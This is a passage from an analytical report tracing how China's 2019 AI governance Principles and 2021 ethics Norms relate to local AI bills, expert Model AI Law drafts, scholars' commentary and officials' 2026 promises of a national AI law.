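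More local laws were still in draft in mid-October 2026. Bills in Jiangsu, Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had reached first reading, and Guangzhou was preparing for a third reading. Guangdong province and Hangzhou had put drafts out for public comment. The bills bring together existing national requirements, including ethics review and algorithm filing, and some go further. Jiangsu's bill would let people ask AI providers for an understandable explanation of algorithmic decisions that may affect their rights in fields such as health care, finance and justice. Hangzhou's draft would require algorithm providers to assess fairness and explainability and tell users about a system's limits. Articles 12, 13 and 16 of the Norms have similar aims, but this is not evidence that local drafters worked from them.

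### Citation, repeated wording and shared themes

Neither the 2022 Opinions nor the two sets of Measures cite the Principles or the Norms, even where they list the texts they are based on. The Progress Law's provisions on ethics review and the new article in the Cybersecurity Law cover the same subject as the two documents but do not cite them or repeat their wording.

The 2022 Opinions have a little more in common with the Principles, since both use "agile governance" as a heading. But the term was already common in policy writing, so the match is weak evidence of influence. Article 3 of the 2023 Measures requires researchers to comply with "S&T ethics norms" in general. These could well include the Norms, but the corresponding article of the 2026 Measures omits the phrase.

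The 2026 Measures repeat some of the Norms' wording. Both texts open with the aim of promoting 公平、公正、和谐、安全 (fairness, justice, harmony and safety), in that order. Article 3 of the Measures lists seven principles, five of which come from the 2022 Opinions. The other two, 保护隐私安全 (protect privacy and security) and 确保可控可信 (ensure controllability and trustworthiness), are identical to the headings of two of the Norms' six basic norms. The drafters most likely took them from the Norms, or from a text that had already borrowed them.

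The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 borrows more openly from the Principles. Its first point sets the goal of AI development as 增进人类共同福祉 (increasing the common well-being of humanity), on condition that it protects social security and respects the rights and interests of humankind. The first principle has the same goal and condition in the same Chinese words. The Initiative's first point leaves out the principle's ban on abuse and malicious use, and adds support for using AI against climate change and biodiversity loss.

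A later passage of the Initiative calls for AI that is 可审核、可监督、可追溯、可信赖 (open to audit and supervision, traceable and trustworthy). The same four terms appear in the same order in the fifth principle. The passage also includes the Norms' phrase on human control. The Expert Committee's language had thus become part of China's official position abroad. But the Initiative is a diplomatic proposal to other governments and gives Chinese companies no new legal duties.

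## Do scholars and drafters treat them as groundwork for an AI law?

People who call the Principles and the Norms groundwork for a national AI law may mean that the law will be based on their values, that it will include rules taken from them, or that China used them as a trial before legislating. These claims need different evidence. Shared values are weak evidence, because most AI ethics documents list much the same ones. If rules were borrowed, the wording should be similar. If there was a trial, someone should have studied how the documents worked in practice and drawn lessons for the law.

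### What legal scholars say

Zheng Zhifeng, a professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, makes the most direct case for turning AI ethics into law. His short essay appears in Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues' *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a forum on whether China needs an AI law. He argues that the law should first set down what China has already learned about governing AI, starting with its experience and consensus on ethics. He then lists useful provisions from local AI laws and answers to industry's problems, such as legal liability. He expects a broad law that leaves many details to later legislation. This supports the idea that ethics documents will supply the law's values, but Zheng names neither the Principles nor the Norms, and his "consensus" could just as well come from the 2022 Opinions on science ethics.

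Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law, another contributor to the forum, wants ethics to come first among an AI law's basic principles. She cites the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative but neither of the Expert Committee's documents. Since the Initiative borrowed from the Principles, she may have picked up some of their language indirectly.

Liu Lu, Yang Xiaolei and Gao Wen (2021), in *我国人工智能伦理监管需求分析及对策研究*, mention the Principles. They also predict that soft norms will very probably become binding law, but this prediction concerns norms that the United States had developed with Japan, South Korea, Germany and other countries, not the Principles. For China, they advise more generally that ethics should lead, because it guides the choice of values, and that law should set the minimum.

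Shen Kui, a law professor at Peking University, names both documents and is much more sceptical about what such texts achieve. In *论软法的实施机制* (2024), he argues that AI ethics norms suffer from an "effectiveness deficit", and he repeats the sociologist Ulrich Beck's comparison of ethics to a bicycle brake on an intercontinental aircraft. In Shen's account, nobody can enforce the norms, their terms are vague, and so many bodies issue them that developers struggle to keep track. Companies also have little reason to comply when speed brings profit.

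Some of Shen's evidence comes from AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin and Zurich, whose list of ethics guidelines included the Principles. By April 2020 the list had more than 160 entries, of which only ten had an enforcement mechanism. He also describes an American experiment in which 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers answered eleven questions about ethical decisions. Those who first saw the ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, did not answer significantly differently from those who had not seen it. This is a reason to doubt that publishing a code changes much by itself, although the experiment did not test a Chinese text, and answering a questionnaire is different from building a product under a deadline.

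Shen thinks AI changes too quickly and has too many uses for law to manage alone. He does not conclude that law should replace these norms, and instead looks for ways to make soft law work better, such as incentives and links with binding rules. He sees soft law as a lasting part of governance rather than as groundwork that would no longer be needed once a statute passed.

Zeng Xiong, Liang Zheng and Zhang Hui (2024), in *人工智能软法治理的优化进路*, describe a move from "soft law first" to soft and hard law working together. They too would keep soft law, with binding law to support it and better procedures for writing it, although the move they describe could suggest that soft law was a trial stage. Their abstract mentions neither the 2019 Principles nor the 2021 Norms.

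Other scholars doubt that ethical norms can be written into a statute unchanged. Li Xueyao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, in *人工智能伦理的法律性质*, identifies three constraints: engineers must be able to build the norm into a system, it must fit the particular setting, and it must work through procedures tied to the technical process. Very little in the Principles meets these conditions as written. Zhao Jingwu (2025), in *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构*, stresses that ethics review rests on non-binding social norms and produces moral judgements. He would require organisations to set up review committees only in sensitive fields, and would use their findings alongside safety assessments. Neither abstract mentions the Principles or the Norms by name.

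Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, reports in the 2024 forum that companies struggle to distinguish legal requirements from ethical ones, and that safety assessments of large models overlap with ethics reviews. She wants the AI law to set up a single system of assessment and review. Copying more ethical principles into a statute without such a system would probably add to the confusion.

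### The Model AI Law of August 2023

The first version of the Model AI Law is an experts' draft from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. It came from a research project on the state of AI ethics review and regulation in China, according to *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0* (2023), an English translation organised by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. This group was more likely than other drafters to build on the Committee's documents. The draft has no official standing, and in Webster and Zhou's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments, Jason Zhou of Concordia AI called it the first step in what would probably be a long process.

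Articles 4 to 9 and 11 contain most of its general principles. The table compares them with the Committee's documents.

| Model Law | Principles | Norms | How close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. AI is people-centred, and humans can continuously supervise and control it | 1, well-being; 5, controllability | Art. 3(1) and 3(4) | Close, especially to the Norms |
| 5. Necessary measures for the safety and security of AI and its data | 5 | Arts. 3(3) and 12 | Same subject |
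| 6. Openness, transparency and explainability | 5 | Art. 12 | Close, but also binds providers and users |
| 7. Developers, providers and users each answer for their own activities | 6 | Art. 3(5) | Closer to the Principles; the Norms do not divide responsibility |
| 8. No unreasonable differential treatment; attention to minors, older people and disabled people | 2 and 3 | Arts. 3(2) and 13 | Same aim, but a firm ban |
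| 9. Encouragement to save energy and resources and protect the environment | 3 | Sustainable development only | Close to the Principles |
| 11. International cooperation and a widely accepted governance framework | 7 | Art. 9 | Closest in wording |

The values overlap substantially, but the wording is often closer to existing statutes. Article 9 of China's Civil Code already contains a "green principle" on saving resources and protecting the environment. The ban on "unreasonable differential treatment" resembles a phrase in Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which also includes openness and transparency as a principle. Lawyers drafting a statute would naturally look to those laws first.

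Article 11 is the article most likely to draw on the Committee's work. It ends with a call for a widely accepted international framework, standards and norms for governing AI, which is almost the same as the call in the seventh principle. This call is a statement of foreign policy and gives companies no duties. The article's passage on taking part in international rule-making and recognising other countries' standards follows Article 12 of the Personal Information Protection Law.

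The Model Law's articles do not cite the Principles or the Norms, although Article 15 does name another policy document, the 2017 Plan. When Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences explained the basis of version 2.0 in the 2024 forum, he listed the departmental rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, the 2023 ethics review measures and Shenzhen's local law, but neither of the Committee's documents. He described the texts he listed as China's first legislative experiments and said that their low legal rank limited what they could do. On his account, these experiments were mainly rules that regulators could enforce.

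### Rules with no source in the two documents

The Model Law's main regulatory tool is a "negative list" of AI products and services. A company would need a permit before developing or providing anything on the list, while products off the list would only need registration within ten working days of launch. A National AI Office would manage the system and normally decide on permits within 45 days of accepting an application. Neither the Principles nor the Norms provide for permits or propose a new regulator.

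The penalties are new as well. Under Article 61 of the Model Law, a company that refused to correct a violation could be fined up to one million yuan. In serious cases the maximum would be 50 million yuan or 4 percent of the previous year's revenue. These two tiers closely follow Article 66 of the Personal Information Protection Law, where the revenue ceiling is 5 percent.

Under Article 25 of the Model Law, permit applicants must have a sound system for science and technology ethics review. Article 40 requires all developers and providers to carry out reviews under national rules, and Article 61 covers breaches of Article 40, so skipping a review could lead to a fine. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms already let regulators fine service providers 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for breaching their duty to set up ethics review. The Model Law would extend fines to all AI developers and providers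 and raise the maximum, but it leaves the content of the review to other regulations and does not make the Norms the standard.

This draft would give limited help to a job applicant whose CV an AI system rejects. Article 36 gives "AI users" a right to an explanation when a system strongly affects individuals' interests, but the draft defines users as people or organisations that make use of AI, which fits the recruiter better than the applicant. The Norms have the same problem. However, Article 66 of the draft would let applicants seek damages if the system infringed their personal rights and the developer had failed in its duties. The developer would then have to prove that it was not at fault.

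### Later experts' drafts

Version 2.0 of the Model Law, from 2024, kept the negative list but reduced the burden on companies. Zhou said in the forum that providers off the list would have to register only once they had enough users, and that companies doing only research and development would not have to register. The AI authority would also set up an expert committee on AI ethics to study ethical problems and guide reviews. Zhou does not mention the existing Expert Committee, which has a similar role in interpreting the Norms, but the new committee would have a basis in law.

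Version 3.0 keeps the same basic design. According to its description, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* covers foundational principles, a negative list with licences and a registry, duties for developers and providers, and liability. The description presents the draft as a move away from regulating sector by sector or only after problems appear.

A separate group of scholars from seven universities, including Zhang Linghan, produced another draft in 2024. Scholars proposed it and no state body has adopted it as a bill, but English readers can easily mistake its status. The translators' introduction to Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* calls it "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law", and AGORA's copy, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*, has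 the status "proposed".

This draft gives ethics the most prominent place. According to CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*, a web page introducing the same translation, Article 3 sets out a "principle of scientific and technological ethics", under which AI must be people-centred, respect freedom and dignity, promote well-being and protect the public interest. The Norms contain all of these values in Articles 3 and 7. The draft's Article 3 also requires developers, providers and users to prevent and control ethical risks "in accordance with law", so what they must do depends on other provisions.

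The draft has a chapter on individual rights, including equality, privacy, the right to know and the right to refuse, and it asks developers to build special functions for people who struggle with digital technology. These provisions develop demands in the Norms. The regulatory design is again new, with extra duties for "critical AI". This category covers AI in critical infrastructure, AI that strongly affects people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models (large general-purpose models) above a certain level of capability. The draft would exempt scientific research and free open-source AI.

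In October 2026, four legal research bodies, three of them at Zhejiang University, published version 1.0 of their own draft AI law. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) introduces it through legal disputes over whether a company may train a model on an illustrator's work without permission, how far a provider is liable when a chatbot gives a wrong answer, and how the victim of an AI face-swapping video can gather evidence and claim their rights. Scholars told Caixin that the draft protects users and addresses companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many procedures before launch. The Norms briefly mention intellectual property and compensation plans but offer little help with any of the three questions.

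### What officials have promised

The government has planned an AI law for several years. In June 2023 the State Council announced in its annual legislative plan that it was preparing to submit a draft to the NPC Standing Committee. The drafting has taken longer than this suggested. On 11 May 2026 the State Council and the Standing Committee published new plans, which are quoted in Chen Lei's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), an interview in Legal Daily. The State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI, along with laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. The Standing Committee listed AI legislation among its preparatory projects, which the responsible bodies should research and draft. It would review a bill when appropriate, but set no date.

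Statements since then have been more forceful but still contain no deadline. On 31 July Jiang Yi, spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, said the commission would speed up the legislative process for an AI law, according to Securities Times' *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026).

Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of department at the agency, gave more detail on 3 November. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that he promised to review China's experience of governing AI and speed up a basic, comprehensive law. He also promised more legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses, as well as safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI's whole life cycle. China still had no national AI law when Caixin reported this the next day.

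Wang's review of past experience could include the Principles and the Norms, though the report does not mention them. His promise on ethical guidelines is more revealing. Article 1 of the Norms, in the text from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, already states the aim of building ethics into AI's whole life cycle. Five years later, the planning agency promised to establish (建立) guidelines with the same scope. It may regard the Norms as inadequate or intend to build on them. Either way, officials seem to expect ethical guidelines to continue alongside the law, so they are less likely to see the Norms mainly as an early version of it.

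### Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin on the route to a law

In the July 2026 Legal Daily interview, Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' Institute of Law, listed China's legislative experience on AI. His list included the Civil Code, the Criminal Law, the Cybersecurity Law with its new AI provisions, the two data laws, and the departmental rules on recommendation algorithms, generative AI and synthetic media. He named neither the Principles nor the Norms. This is only moderate evidence against the idea that lawyers see the two documents as a first stage of legislation, since the interviewer had asked about legislation and soft law was arguably off the subject. Later in the interview, Zhi named a non-binding text, the Global AI Governance Initiative, and said that China should turn it into practical measures.

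Zhi wants laws for particular sectors and problems first, and a single AI law only once lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how the existing rules perform. He argues that China's small, quick pieces of legislation have dealt effectively with real problems, and that sectoral laws can be more precise because industries differ so much. A law that tried to cover everything, he argues, could end up as empty principles. Lawmakers would meanwhile learn what works from court cases, local laws and legislative experiments. He also wants to raise the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment to a higher legal rank. Ethics documents have no part in this trial stage before a national law.

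Others question whether a single law is the right goal. Li Xueyao told the newspaper Procuratorate Daily that China should pursue its aims as far as possible by repeatedly revising existing branches of law (*破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？*, 2026). In the same article, Liu Yanhong of China University of Political Science and Law rejected both a single law and scattered legislation, and proposed a coordinated model between the two. If China followed Li's approach, the values in the Principles could still enter the law through amendments to many statutes.

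Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, leaves more room for something like the Principles. He told Legal Daily that legislation should focus on a two-part framework. An "agenda framework" would guide or require everyone in the AI industry to pay attention to key social values and rights, while a "governance framework" would settle who decides what and by which procedures. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) gives excerpts in English but merges his answers with Zhi's, so readers cannot tell that the agenda framework is Dai's idea.

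Dai wants an agenda framework to set out which values the industry should consider, and the Principles and the Norms are already an attempt to do this. A law could take over that function without copying any of their articles. But Dai does not mention either document, and he traces China's experience of governing AI to its regulation of social media, online games and e-commerce. His governance framework would also need much more than the Committee wrote, because the Norms do not assign powers to specific agencies.
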